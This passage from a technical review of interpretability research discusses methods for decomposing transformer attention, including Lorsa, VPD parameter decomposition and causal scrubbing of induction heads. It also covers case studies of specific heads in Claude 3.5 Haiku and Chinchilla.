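Jermyn and colleagues then allowed each feature to use only one head. For the same reconstruction error, these single-head transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features. The features also looked worse and much more often connected tokens with no apparent relation. They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

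He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, came closer to a working replacement layer. They trained Lorsa on every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, about 6,000 units replace Pythia's 12 heads, and about 32,000 replace Llama's 32. Unit $u$ reads a single number $v^u_j$ from each token and combines these numbers using its own attention weights:

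$$z^u_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^u_{ij}\, v^u_j .$$

It then writes $z^u_i$ in one fixed direction. At each position, only the units with the largest values (64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama) contribute to the output.

He et al. wanted QK circuits as simple as the outputs, but the reconstruction got much worse when the QK circuits had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads. Jermyn et al. had similar trouble with QK diagonalisation. He et al. therefore kept the QK circuits full-sized and, to save parameters, had each group of 64 or 128 units share one. The rebuilt layer has eight times as many attention patterns as the original, and each is as hard to explain as an original head's.

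Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in a layer's output unexplained. Starting from the original heads' QK weights instead of random ones made almost no difference (11.2% against 11.3%), but keeping those weights fixed raised the unexplained variance to 12.4%. He et al. conclude that Lorsa learns something that isn't in the original QK weights. This improves the reconstruction but raises doubt about its faithfulness, because a unit could predict the output well while attending to different tokens from the heads it replaces.

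The interpretability test had GPT-4o describe a unit from examples and then use the description to predict where the unit would be active and which tokens it would draw on. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoder features across Pythia's layers, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Both methods scored worse in deeper layers.

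Lorsa works well on some lookups. For the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and one to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three other units identify 62 the same way.

But Lorsa hasn't yet produced circuits. In early attempts, He et al. looked for units that affect where later units attend, as a previous-token head does for an induction head, and found none. Most of the units are never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) suggests that this is partly because attention outputs lie in a small subspace, while the units' starting weights are chosen at random without regard to it. Starting the units inside that subspace greatly reduced the number that were never active and improved the reconstruction.

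### Are broad patterns an artefact?

In another experiment, Jermyn and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoder features without any attention step, and moved each one through a single head. Many of these features attended broadly or mixed several behaviours, and were much harder to interpret than transcoder features. Diffuse attention may therefore sometimes be an artefact of studying the wrong units.

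The experiment doesn't establish this, because it changed two things at once. Each feature had only one head, and the features were trained without regard to how attention would move them. The single-head transcoders had the same limit, but their features were trained together with the attention step. Jermyn and colleagues describe those features as connecting unrelated tokens, not as attending broadly, so the one-head limit alone probably didn't cause the broad attention.

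The head's attention weights were also the same whichever features moved through it. A feature's apparent attention pattern is each token's weight multiplied by the feature's activation at that token. Suppose a head gives each of 1,000 tokens a weight of 0.001. A feature active on two of them will look like a lookup of those two tokens, and a feature active on 500 will look diffuse, but the head's effective number of positions is 1,000 in both cases. A change of features can therefore make attention look broader or narrower even when the attention weights stay the same.

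This matters for the *thematic anchors* that He and colleagues found in Llama using Lorsa. These units carry information from topical keywords to all the later tokens in a sentence. One responds to words about presidency, and others to alcohol addiction, medication instructions or terms of service. The evidence that they attend selectively is the product $A^u_{ij} v^u_j$, which would look the same if the unit attended evenly to all tokens and read a non-zero number only from the keywords. In that case, a thematic anchor would work like the token lists that Gibson found behind GPT-2's context neurons. Plotting the attention weights alone would distinguish the two explanations.

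Broad attention could still be an artefact if its effects cancel between heads. Suppose head 1 gives "Paris" a weight of 0.5 and each of 100 other tokens 0.005. Head 2 also gives each of those 100 tokens 0.005, and gives the rest of its attention to a sink. If later layers use only the difference between the two heads' outputs, the 100 tokens have no effect and the pair looks up "Paris". One could test for this by removing the 100 tokens' contributions while keeping the other weights fixed. Removing them from both heads should change almost nothing, but removing them from only one should disturb the output. Jermyn and colleagues report no such test.

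Cancellation can't explain every diffuse head. In the bracket counter that Gao and colleagues found, the head's query is nearly zero, so it attends evenly across positions no matter which features we use to describe it. The model's errors on long lists showed that it relies on this even attention.

The training objective of these designs may also hide diffuse heads. Averaging shrinks a head's output, so leaving out an average of 100 unrelated vectors adds only about a hundredth as much squared error as leaving out a lookup of one vector. Lorsa also keeps only the units with the largest values, so diffuse heads could easily make up more than their share of the 11% of variance it leaves unexplained. Its results don't cover attention over several thousand tokens, because He and colleagues trained on texts of 256 tokens for Pythia and 1,024 for Llama.

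### How strong is the evidence for attention superposition?

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that they had become more confident that attention superposition exists, both between the heads of a layer and between layers. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, wrote that they suspected it exists but had no confirmed example in a real language model. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one rests on average results over many features, while Luger and colleagues want a particular behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but becomes clear from several together.

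Duplicated features are a simpler explanation for the average results. If two heads both perform induction and each contributes half the effect, one transcoder feature that can use both heads covers them, but features restricted to a single head need one copy per head. This doubles the L0, even though each head is easy to understand. Similarly, Luger and colleagues exclude Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-breaking heads because each makes sense individually.

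Lorsa's results raise the same question. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues calculated how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each Lorsa unit. About half of the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. In their main text, they report that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which matches the share that needed three or more. The unit they describe in most detail raises the probability of "you" by induction and draws almost equally on two induction heads.

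Heads that look like duplicates may also do different jobs. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in the same layer, and Kissane and colleagues found that one of them specialises in longer matches. On random text, its average attention to the expected token rose from less than 0.3 to more than 0.7 once at least two tokens in a row matched. In real text, shortening the match to one token cut its attention from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head still averaged 0.43. A method that combined the two heads into one induction feature would hide this difference.

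The evidence for superposition between layers comes from a different kind of model. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which they chose because they had the clearest induction heads. A joint autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones with the same error. But a value vector only contains what a head could copy from a token. If the heads in both layers can read "this token is Sally", separate autoencoders need two features for it, while a joint one needs one. The result is good evidence that the layers represent the same information, but it doesn't show that their heads carry out a behaviour together.

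Together, these results suggest that a layer can be described more compactly using units other than single heads. It is still unclear whether heads share behaviours the way they do in the toy models.

Luger and colleagues would particularly like to find a behaviour hidden in the weak activations of many heads, each of which looks interpretable when strongly active. In each head, such a behaviour might look like a diffuse background to the head's main function, so diffuse attention is a reasonable place to search for it.

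### What one direction per unit does to copying

Each unit in the autoencoders, the multi-token transcoders and Lorsa writes in one direction. According to Luger and colleagues, this could in principle separate a polysemantic head's functions, since they write in different directions, and bring together a behaviour spread over several heads, since the heads' contributions add up to one direction. But a behaviour that needs many directions gets split into many units.

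Copying is the clearest case. An induction head copies whatever word it attends to, and the four-step account describes this with one rule for all words. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features, each for a single token, such as "'board' comes next by induction". Lorsa has separate induction units for "you", for last names and for abbreviations. Each unit is easy to interpret, but together they obscure the one rule that produces them all.

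Jermyn and colleagues tried to recover the larger behaviours by grouping features with similar head loadings. They expected many small groups for narrow rules and a few large ones for copying. The group sizes followed a power law with no gap between small and large, so there is no obvious number of directions to allow per unit. Only the replacement layer let this number vary, and they couldn't get it to work well.

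The split does more harm when copying is diffuse. An induction head copies one word at a time, so only a few of the many units are active at any position. Suppose another head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens and copies the 400 different words they include all at once. With one unit per word and a limit of 128 active units, Lorsa would have to leave out at least 272 of those words. We can describe this head briefly by saying that it averages the identities of the words so far, but a sparse list of words can't express that average.

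Luger and colleagues would like these methods applied to a few early heads that researchers already understand. GPT-2's contextual heads would be a good choice for broad attention, because Gibson's kernels and token lists predict where a correct set of units should attend and what they should write.

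## Does decomposing the weights work better than decomposing the activations?

The main doubt about Lorsa was that a replacement layer can reproduce the original layer's output while attending to different tokens. Goodfire, an interpretability company, avoids this problem by decomposing the model's existing weight matrices. It published its method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), in May 2026. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) claims that VPD gives, perhaps for the first time, a "satisfying decomposition" of attention computations that may involve several heads.

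### How VPD splits up a model

VPD writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} .$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes in one direction, $u_c$. There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so VPD looks for one in which the model needs only a few pieces at any given token. Training works as follows:

1. A second neural network reads the model's activations and gives each piece a *causal importance* $g$ between 0 and 1 at every position. At 1, the model can't do without the piece there. At 0, it should make no difference whether the piece stays, goes or becomes weaker.
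2. VPD multiplies each piece by a mask $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact whatever $r$ is, while a piece with an importance of 0 can take any strength.
3. It runs the model with the masked pieces and measures the *KL divergence* between the new output and the original one. This is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero if they match.
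4. It does this with random values of $r$, and also with values that an optimiser has chosen to do as much damage as possible.
5. It adjusts the pieces and the second network to reduce the divergence, with a penalty for high importance values.

Varying the unimportant pieces prevents VPD from producing a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. VPD could otherwise create one piece for each training text, mark it as the only important piece on that text, and reproduce every output perfectly. Such a table fails the test because pieces created for other texts are added back in arbitrary combinations and corrupt the output.

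*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested an earlier version of the method, which used only random masks, on toy models with known mechanisms. Random masks are too weak a test because their errors tend to cancel. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant pieces each change a logit by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Random strengths typically shift the logit by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes only the 50 pieces that lower the logit raises it by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, they found masks that made the output worse than random.

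Testing combinations also helps with redundancy. If a head copies the same information from 100 identical tokens, VPD can't mark half of the copies as unimportant, because the adversary could remove that half together and halve the head's output. If two pieces have effects that cancel, both count as important, because removing only one would change the output.

### A small model in 10,000 pieces

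Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with 67 million parameters, four layers, six heads per layer and a context of 512 tokens. They decomposed its 24 weight matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the embeddings. VPD could have used 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Share of the original training needed to reach this loss |
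|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The small difference between the losses matters at this stage of training. With only the 205 or so pieces that VPD marks as important, the model does no better than it did after 12% of its training. That is still respectable for the field. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, whereas they decomposed every layer.

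The VPD paper's direct comparison with activation-based methods covers only the MLPs. With each method's standard training, VPD lost less performance than transcoders for the same number of active parts. VPD no longer had a clear lead when the methods were trained and tested on a range of matching objectives, although the transcoders overfitted to their own objective and VPD did not. VPD also kept about the same number of parts alive when it had room for four times as many, while larger transcoders split their features into narrower ones. These results are encouraging, but they can't show whether VPD handles attention better than Lorsa or multi-token transcoders do.

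Based on the dimensions the paper lists, the network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It reads activations from every layer and position, including later positions. So even if each of the 205 pieces is easy to understand, there may be no simple account of why the model needs those 205.

### An attention score as a sum over pairs

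Once the query and key matrices are in pieces, the attention score in head $h$ becomes a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece:

$$s^h_{ij} \approx \sum_{c,c'} \underbrace{(v_c \cdot x_i)}_{\text{query position}} \; \underbrace{(u^h_c)^{\top} R_{i-j}\, u^h_{c'}}_{\text{weights and distance}} \; \underbrace{(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)}_{\text{key position}} .$$

The first factor is how strongly the query position activates the query piece, and the last is how strongly the key position activates the key piece. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance between the two positions, which enters through $R_{i-j}$, the rotation that the model's rotary embeddings apply for that distance. Plotting the middle factor against distance for each pair and each head therefore shows at which distances the pair raises or lowers attention.

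Each piece reads a single direction but has a separate output vector $u^h_c$ for each head, so it can act in all six heads of a layer. Most of the query and key pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues examined have some weight in every head. They treat this as only weak evidence that heads share computations, because VPD does nothing to confine a piece to one head.

Most of the paper's analysis concerns the second layer (layer 1 in the paper's numbering). It has 15 live query pieces and 48 live key pieces, so 720 pairs cover nearly everything that determines attention in that layer, on any text. With QK attribution, a single attention score can have 10,000 feature pairs. But the second layer is probably the easiest to analyse, because it has 848 live pieces in total, while the first and last layers have more than 3,400 each.

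### Three behaviours

Query piece 316 and key piece 329 together raise attention to recent tokens and have a weak or negative effect further back. The model needs the query piece at 96.7% of positions and the key piece at 99.8%. Their effect is clearest in head L1H1, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token on average. The same pair also acts in the layer's other heads, apparently except L1H4, so labelling L1H1 a previous-token head would capture only part of the behaviour.

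Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by ablating query pieces one at a time. Ablating piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. But they measured average attention over many positions, and a piece that matters only after certain words could hardly change that average, so the test could have missed it.

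Piece 316 also pairs with other key pieces, so ablating it removes more than one behaviour. A more specific test subtracted only the contribution of the pair 316 and 329 from the attention scores, and it also destroyed the attention to recent tokens. Together, the tests are good evidence that this pair causes the pattern. However, they don't measure the effect on the model's predictions, and it is unclear what the heads copy from these tokens. The heads appear to read mostly different information, but the overlap between them was close to what random matrices would give.

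**Attention to earlier punctuation.** Query piece 316 also pairs with key piece 119, which the model needs on 16% of tokens. These tokens are mostly punctuation marks, brackets and newlines, plus some common words such as "the" and "and". The pair's effect is strongest at longer distances, and its range differs between heads. L1H2 attends only mildly to punctuation, and only when it is very recent. L1H0 and L1H5 reach back a few tokens, and L1H4 reaches back many.

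The value pieces most closely associated with key piece 119 suggest what the heads copy. In the paper's online version, the labels for these pieces include opening brackets, closing brackets, and newlines and indentation. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this information helps the model keep track of open brackets, lists and quotations. Their evidence for the pair comes from its weights and from example prompts, and they don't report ablating it.

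One case study does connect the pair to a prediction. After `< u , v`, the model gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 0.547. In the second layer, "v" attends to the opening bracket through both key pieces, 329 and 119. Ablating the layer's attention output pieces at "v" cut the probability to 0.015. The model therefore relies on this layer for this prediction, but because the ablation removed both behaviours together, it can't show how much each contributes.

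**Attention from linking verbs to "it" or "there".** Query piece 308 activates strongly on most linking verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems". This usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because these words activate the matching key pieces. Key piece 218 responds to "it", and key piece 485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". After "she" or "they", the query piece is just as active but usually has little effect. The query piece acts with both key pieces mainly in L1H3 and less in L1H5.

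The rule is crude, so a verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. In a text with 50 earlier uses of "it", such a rule could easily produce diffuse attention.

### Taking a mixed pattern apart

The most useful result for diffuse attention is that one query piece that is nearly always active can pair with different key pieces. A head's attention may then look like an unexplained mixture even though a few simple rules produce it. Suppose a head has 20 key positions. One pair of pieces adds 3 to the score of the previous token and 1 to the score of the token before that, and another pair adds 2 to the score of each of four commas further back.

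| Pairs in use | Previous token | Token before it | Four commas | Other 14 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% | 4% | 45% | 21% |
| Recent tokens only | 49% | 7% | 10% | 34% |
| Commas only | 2% | 2% | 65% | 31% |

With both pairs, the effective number of positions is about 7, and a plot of the weights might make the head look like it loosely averages the context. The decomposition recovers the two rules, but it can't be used to determine what share of the attention comes from each, because the pairs' contributions add up in the scores, not in the weights. For example, removing the comma rule raises the attention on the previous token from 30% to 49%, although the first rule hasn't changed. Neither rule accounts for the 21% on the other tokens, which get some weight only because the softmax never gives exactly zero.

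These pairs also suggest how to extend Gibson's account of GPT-2 to models with rotary embeddings. If pieces 316 and 329 have a roughly constant activation, their pair contributes a positional kernel, a score that depends only on distance. Piece 119 then adds the effect of content. This effect also depends on distance, as Gibson feared might happen with rotary embeddings, since the second layer favours punctuation more strongly at some distances than at others. A version of the frozen-denominator method for this layer would need a separate distance curve for each key piece.

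### What the adversary can still break

VPD's own test shows that its lists of important pieces are incomplete. With 20 steps to search for damaging masks, the adversary produces a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model. The divergence rises to 3.8 at 80 steps, 25 at 160 and 40 at 320. Giving every token the same probability would produce a divergence of about 8, so an adversary with enough steps can make the model confidently wrong by changing only pieces that VPD labels unimportant.

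Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. Circuits that a model isn't using still add a little noise, which normally cancels out. If an adversary removes all the noise except what pushes in one direction, the remaining noise may add up to enough to change the output. Gross and colleagues encountered the same problem with worst-case proofs, and diffuse heads are especially vulnerable to it.

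The paper does not settle how robust a decomposition must be. It suggests, as a practical standard, that a decomposition should withstand the ablations researchers are likely to perform. This seems reasonable for editing a model, but it means that whether a decomposition is "faithful" depends on how someone plans to use the explanation.

The size of a circuit depends heavily on the test used. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Six pieces are enough to reproduce this prediction, and they raise the probability to 0.895. They form two routes. One uses attention to the previous token in the last layer to carry the information that a princess is female to the next word. The other supplies the information that a pronoun may follow the verb "lost". But when an adversary can vary the remaining pieces, the probability of "her" drops below 0.0005.

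A graph that Bushnaq and colleagues optimised against the adversary has 150 pieces and keeps the probability at 0.443. They explain its two main routes but don't attempt to explain the whole graph. It is more faithful than the short circuit, which is unfaithful by this test, but it is too long to follow, even though the prediction comes after only three words.

### Heads that are always averaging

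None of the three behaviours involves averaging the whole context. L1H4 comes closest because it attends to punctuation far back in the text, but nobody has worked out what it computes from those tokens or how later layers use the result.

VPD may struggle with layers that contain several averaging heads, because it relies on the model needing different pieces at different times. Suppose a model needs two pieces at every token. For any number $k$,

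$$u_1 v_1^{\top} + u_2 v_2^{\top} = u_1 (v_1 + k v_2)^{\top} + (u_2 - k u_1)\, v_2^{\top} .$$

The right-hand side is also a sum of two rank-1 pieces, and the model would need both at every token too. Both versions give the same matrix with the same number of important pieces, so VPD does not favor the one that corresponds to two separate mechanisms.

This doesn't rule out VPD finding always-active behaviours in general, because it penalises frequent use only mildly. With the paper's settings, the penalty per use is about 1.6 times as large for an always-active piece as for a piece needed at 1% of positions. Pieces 316 and 329 show that VPD can find a behaviour that operates almost everywhere, at least if there is little else of that kind in the same matrices.

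GPT-2's first layer would be harder because it has six contextual heads that are always averaging. If their kernels are as similar as Gibson's approximation assumes, a single query–key pair might cover all six. Otherwise, VPD could blend kernels from different heads. VPD should do better with what the heads copy, since different tokens would need different value pieces. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, others have applied the earlier, random-mask version to one layer of GPT-2 Small, but did not measure how well the result withstands adversarial masks.

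### Has anyone decomposed an attention layer?

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls attention one of the field's most persistent bottlenecks and previous approaches "half solutions". It says VPD can automatically find attention computations that span several heads. One day before Goodfire published the paper, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic released HeadVis, a tool for inspecting individual heads, and said they had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

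The two groups disagree less than it seems. Luger and colleagues wouldn't count attention to recent tokens as an example of superposition, because it is obvious in L1H1 alone and the weaker versions in other heads make sense individually. Bushnaq and colleagues don't call it superposition either, because they use that term only when a layer performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over.

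The heads might instead share a piece only because sharing makes VPD's description shorter. Suppose six heads had each learned to attend to recent tokens independently, and each formed its query from the same direction in the residual stream. VPD would probably describe all six with one query piece, because six separate pieces would carry a much larger penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues could test this by removing piece 316 from one head at a time and then from several heads together. If the heads work independently, removing it from several heads should change the model's predictions by roughly the sum of the individual effects, unless the heads also copy the same information.

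VPD has turned the attention scores in one layer of a small model into a manageable list of pairs, a few of which researchers can already interpret. But a satisfying account of the layer would also have to explain what the heads copy and how the rest of the model uses it. The paper's October 2026 version reports the same figures as the May version and adds no results for a larger language model.

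## Which heads have resisted a faithful account?

Incomplete accounts also occur outside small research methods and broad heads. When Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to test the four-step account of induction, which describes one of the sharpest kinds of head, the account preserved only about a third of the heads' contribution. Accounts of diffuse heads therefore shouldn't have to meet a standard that the account of the best-understood sharp head doesn't meet.

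### What the simple account of induction leaves out

In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), Redwood's researchers studied a small model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. They tested it on texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help predict the next token. The model's loss on these texts was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers ran its two induction heads on a different text. They score a hypothesis by the share of this 0.053 increase that disappears when only what is irrelevant under the hypothesis comes from the other text.

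Under the four-step account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on what the previous-token head wrote, and its value only on the attended token. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together, and revised the account several times.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four-step account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
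| Add the average attention that all first-layer heads give to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let the query and key depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave the previous-token head and the heads that find copies of the current token intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, for the query, treat the copy-finding heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
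| In addition, for the key, let the previous-token head behave differently at certain tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Some of Olsson and colleagues guessed roughly the 35% result when Redwood's researchers described the experiment and asked them to predict the outcome.

The first revision helps because many first-layer heads put some of their attention on the current token, which changes that token's vector in a predictable way. The induction heads have presumably learned to use the changed vector. The second revision allows longer matches. In "Mr. Dursley … Mrs. Durs", for example, the model can match both "D" and "urs" before predicting "ley".

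The highest score, 91%, comes from the vaguest hypothesis, which doesn't describe what the intact heads do. The final version is more specific and scores 89%, but it needs a list of exceptions because the previous-token head behaves differently after curly quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to". The researchers say even this list is clearly somewhat wrong.

One of the copy-finding heads can look diffuse. At the last "Democratic" in a political text, it attends to every copy of the word so far. Averaged over many texts, its attention falls mostly on the current token, with some on the opening marker and the rest spread thinly over everything else, because copies can occur anywhere. The second revision used this average and so misdescribed the head. But in the first layer of this model, all copies of a word have the same value vector, so attending to five copies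 gives the same output as attending to one. A hypothesis that ignored the breadth of the pattern therefore did well.

### Three heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Causal scrubbing measures how much an account misses on a chosen set of texts. HeadVis, the tool from Luger and colleagues, shows what a head does across a broad sample of texts, including ones unrelated to the task for which the head was first noticed. One of their four examples was easy to explain, and the other three were harder. The easy one is an induction head that matches rhymes, so that the end of "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream".

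Gurnee and colleagues had studied the line-width head, an early head, because it attends from one newline to the previous one. Claude's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head also attends from the second part to the first. It attends between parts of long words too, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for these three behaviours, and Luger and colleagues found few examples that fit none of them.

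But researchers can identify a head's behaviour and still lack an accurate rule for it. QK attributions suggested that a "1" at the key position matches any three-digit ending at the query position. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The attributions had not revealed this cutoff because each one explains the attention in a single example. The rule they suggested is right for 987 of the 1,000 years, but the 13 it gets wrong, 1987 to 1999, are probably among the most common in web text.

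Kamath and colleagues found the **answer-selection head** through multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature. But none of its strongest examples in ordinary text are multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found similar matches in a function that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it.

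Different features are active in each of these texts, and the head's queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters. The features for relevant content are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close to each other. For the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature are all about years. Luger and colleagues therefore guess that the answer-selection head has one general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced of this.

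They also say they don't have a precise enough hypothesis to test. "It attends to relevant content" rules out very little, because almost any attended token is relevant in some sense. A testable description would predict which of several relevant tokens the head attends to in a new text. A language model could then check every example against that description and report the ones that don't fit.

The third head, the **odd-one-out head**, attends mostly between places, but also between some people and sports teams. In one text, it attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team most associated with the basketball player Jason Kidd. In sentences that Luger and colleagues then wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

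A test of the pattern used 185 generated sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, although one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking one of the five cities at random would select the foreign one 20% of the time.

The pattern is also visible in the QK circuit. Luger and colleagues computed a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, then subtracted each group's mean. The mean cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities was −0.47, compared with +0.01 for other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign. They call this *same-set suppression* because the head reduces attention to a country's own cities and has little effect on attention to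 the others.

Suppression alone can't pick out a foreign city in a long text. Suppose the cities that belong score −3 and all other tokens score 0. In a 1,000-token text, the foreign city then gets about 0.1% of the attention, the same as a word like "the". The head presumably also has a general preference for places, which these cosine similarities can't show because subtracting the averages removes whatever all the countries or all the cities have in common.

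One of the more confusing examples in ordinary text does fit the rule. In an account of a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The largest term in the attention score pairs an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10.

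Still, the rule doesn't describe what the head does in ordinary text. Some of the head's examples there have nothing to do with places. In others, it attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. Many are hard to classify either way. The 185 sentences couldn't show this because each contained an odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated part of what the head does with places.

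In the Zambia test, Luger and colleagues also tried the other 51 African countries in place of Ivory Coast. The median attention to "a" was 0.27, less than a third of the value for Ivory Coast. All of these countries are out of place in a text about Zambia, so the attention must also depend on something else, which remains unexplained.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

An earlier study of a large model had a similar result. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. The study investigated how the model finds the letter of the correct option once it has worked out which option is correct.

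Forty-five components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, together account for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Patching all 45 recovered most of the model's performance. The most important heads are *correct letter heads*, which attend from the last token of the prompt to the letter of the correct option and copy it. Earlier heads supply their queries by moving information from the text of the correct option to the last token.

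With the usual labels A to D, Lieberum and colleagues could reduce the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, and tested this by varying the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the options had no significant effect. When they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads didn't seem to contribute at all, although Chinchilla did badly on that version.

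The queries and keys for the new labels pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but they were shorter. Because a score multiplies a query by a key, if both are half as long, the differences between scores shrink to a quarter. Suppose the correct letter normally scores 4 higher than each of the other three, which gives it 95% of the attention on the four letters. If that lead shrinks to 1, it gets 48%. A head can therefore follow the same rule on unfamiliar labels and still lose much of its effect because its attention is more diffuse.

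Lieberum and colleagues wrote the heads' algorithm as a few lines of pseudocode and called the keys "item numbers". They say such names are correct only to a first approximation, because an item's number shouldn't depend on whether its label is B or 2.

Later studies found a similar preference for familiar labels in other models. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) patched activations at the last token in Llama 3.1, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 models and traced the choice of letter to attention in one to three middle layers. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo and Qwen models sometimes favoured A, B, C or D at first and switched to the labels in the prompt only in a late layer.

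Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found evidence of two stages in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear classifiers to read the model's choice from the residual stream. Right after the last option, the classifiers could identify the chosen option's position in the list, even when the letters were shuffled. They could identify its letter only near the end of the prompt. But patching the directions the classifiers used had almost no effect right after the options and a strong effect at the last token. Wong and colleagues haven't shown how the model uses the early information to produce a letter.

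Researchers also disagree about how models choose an option in multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer by moving a "correct answer" feature from one option to another. The LessWrong post *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that a model can't mark an option as correct while reading it if the question comes after the options. Some Llama 3 models still handle this order well. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 92% on school science questions with the options first and 99% with the question first. Nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects on the answer in both orders, so the post argues that "correct answer" features can't be the main mechanism.

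That conclusion may be too strong. Direct effects mostly identify heads near the end of a circuit, and these may only convert a chosen option into its letter. Two different mechanisms could each choose an option and then use the same heads to produce its letter, which would fit the two stages Wong and colleagues describe. The post acknowledges that its method couldn't detect this.

### Sorting the failures by cause

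These cases suggest five obstacles to a faithful account, and only some of them get worse when attention is diffuse.

| Obstacle | Example | Worse with diffuse attention? |
|---|---|---|
| One head has several behaviours | The line-width head also handles years and long words | No, but the behaviours are harder to find |
| Several heads share one behaviour | No confirmed example of attention superposition in a large language model | No, but each contribution is smaller |
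| A behaviour has irreducibly high rank | Possibly the answer-selection head | Only for what the head copies |
| Keys compete for attention | The odd-one-out head | Yes, especially with dozens of similar keys |
| Earlier heads move information onto unrelated tokens | Zambian features at "a" | Yes |

**Several behaviours in one head.** The line-width head has three unrelated behaviours and attends to a specific token in each, so having several behaviours can make a head hard to explain even when its attention isn't diffuse. This problem seems to be common, since Kissane and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several roles.

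Diffuse behaviour is easier to miss, however. To look for clusters, HeadVis selects the pairs of tokens for which the head writes the largest outputs. Suppose a head looks up one token with a weight of 0.9 at 1% of positions, and averages 1,000 tokens at all the others. If the value vectors have similar lengths, all of the selected pairs will come from the lookup, and the head will appear to have only that behaviour.

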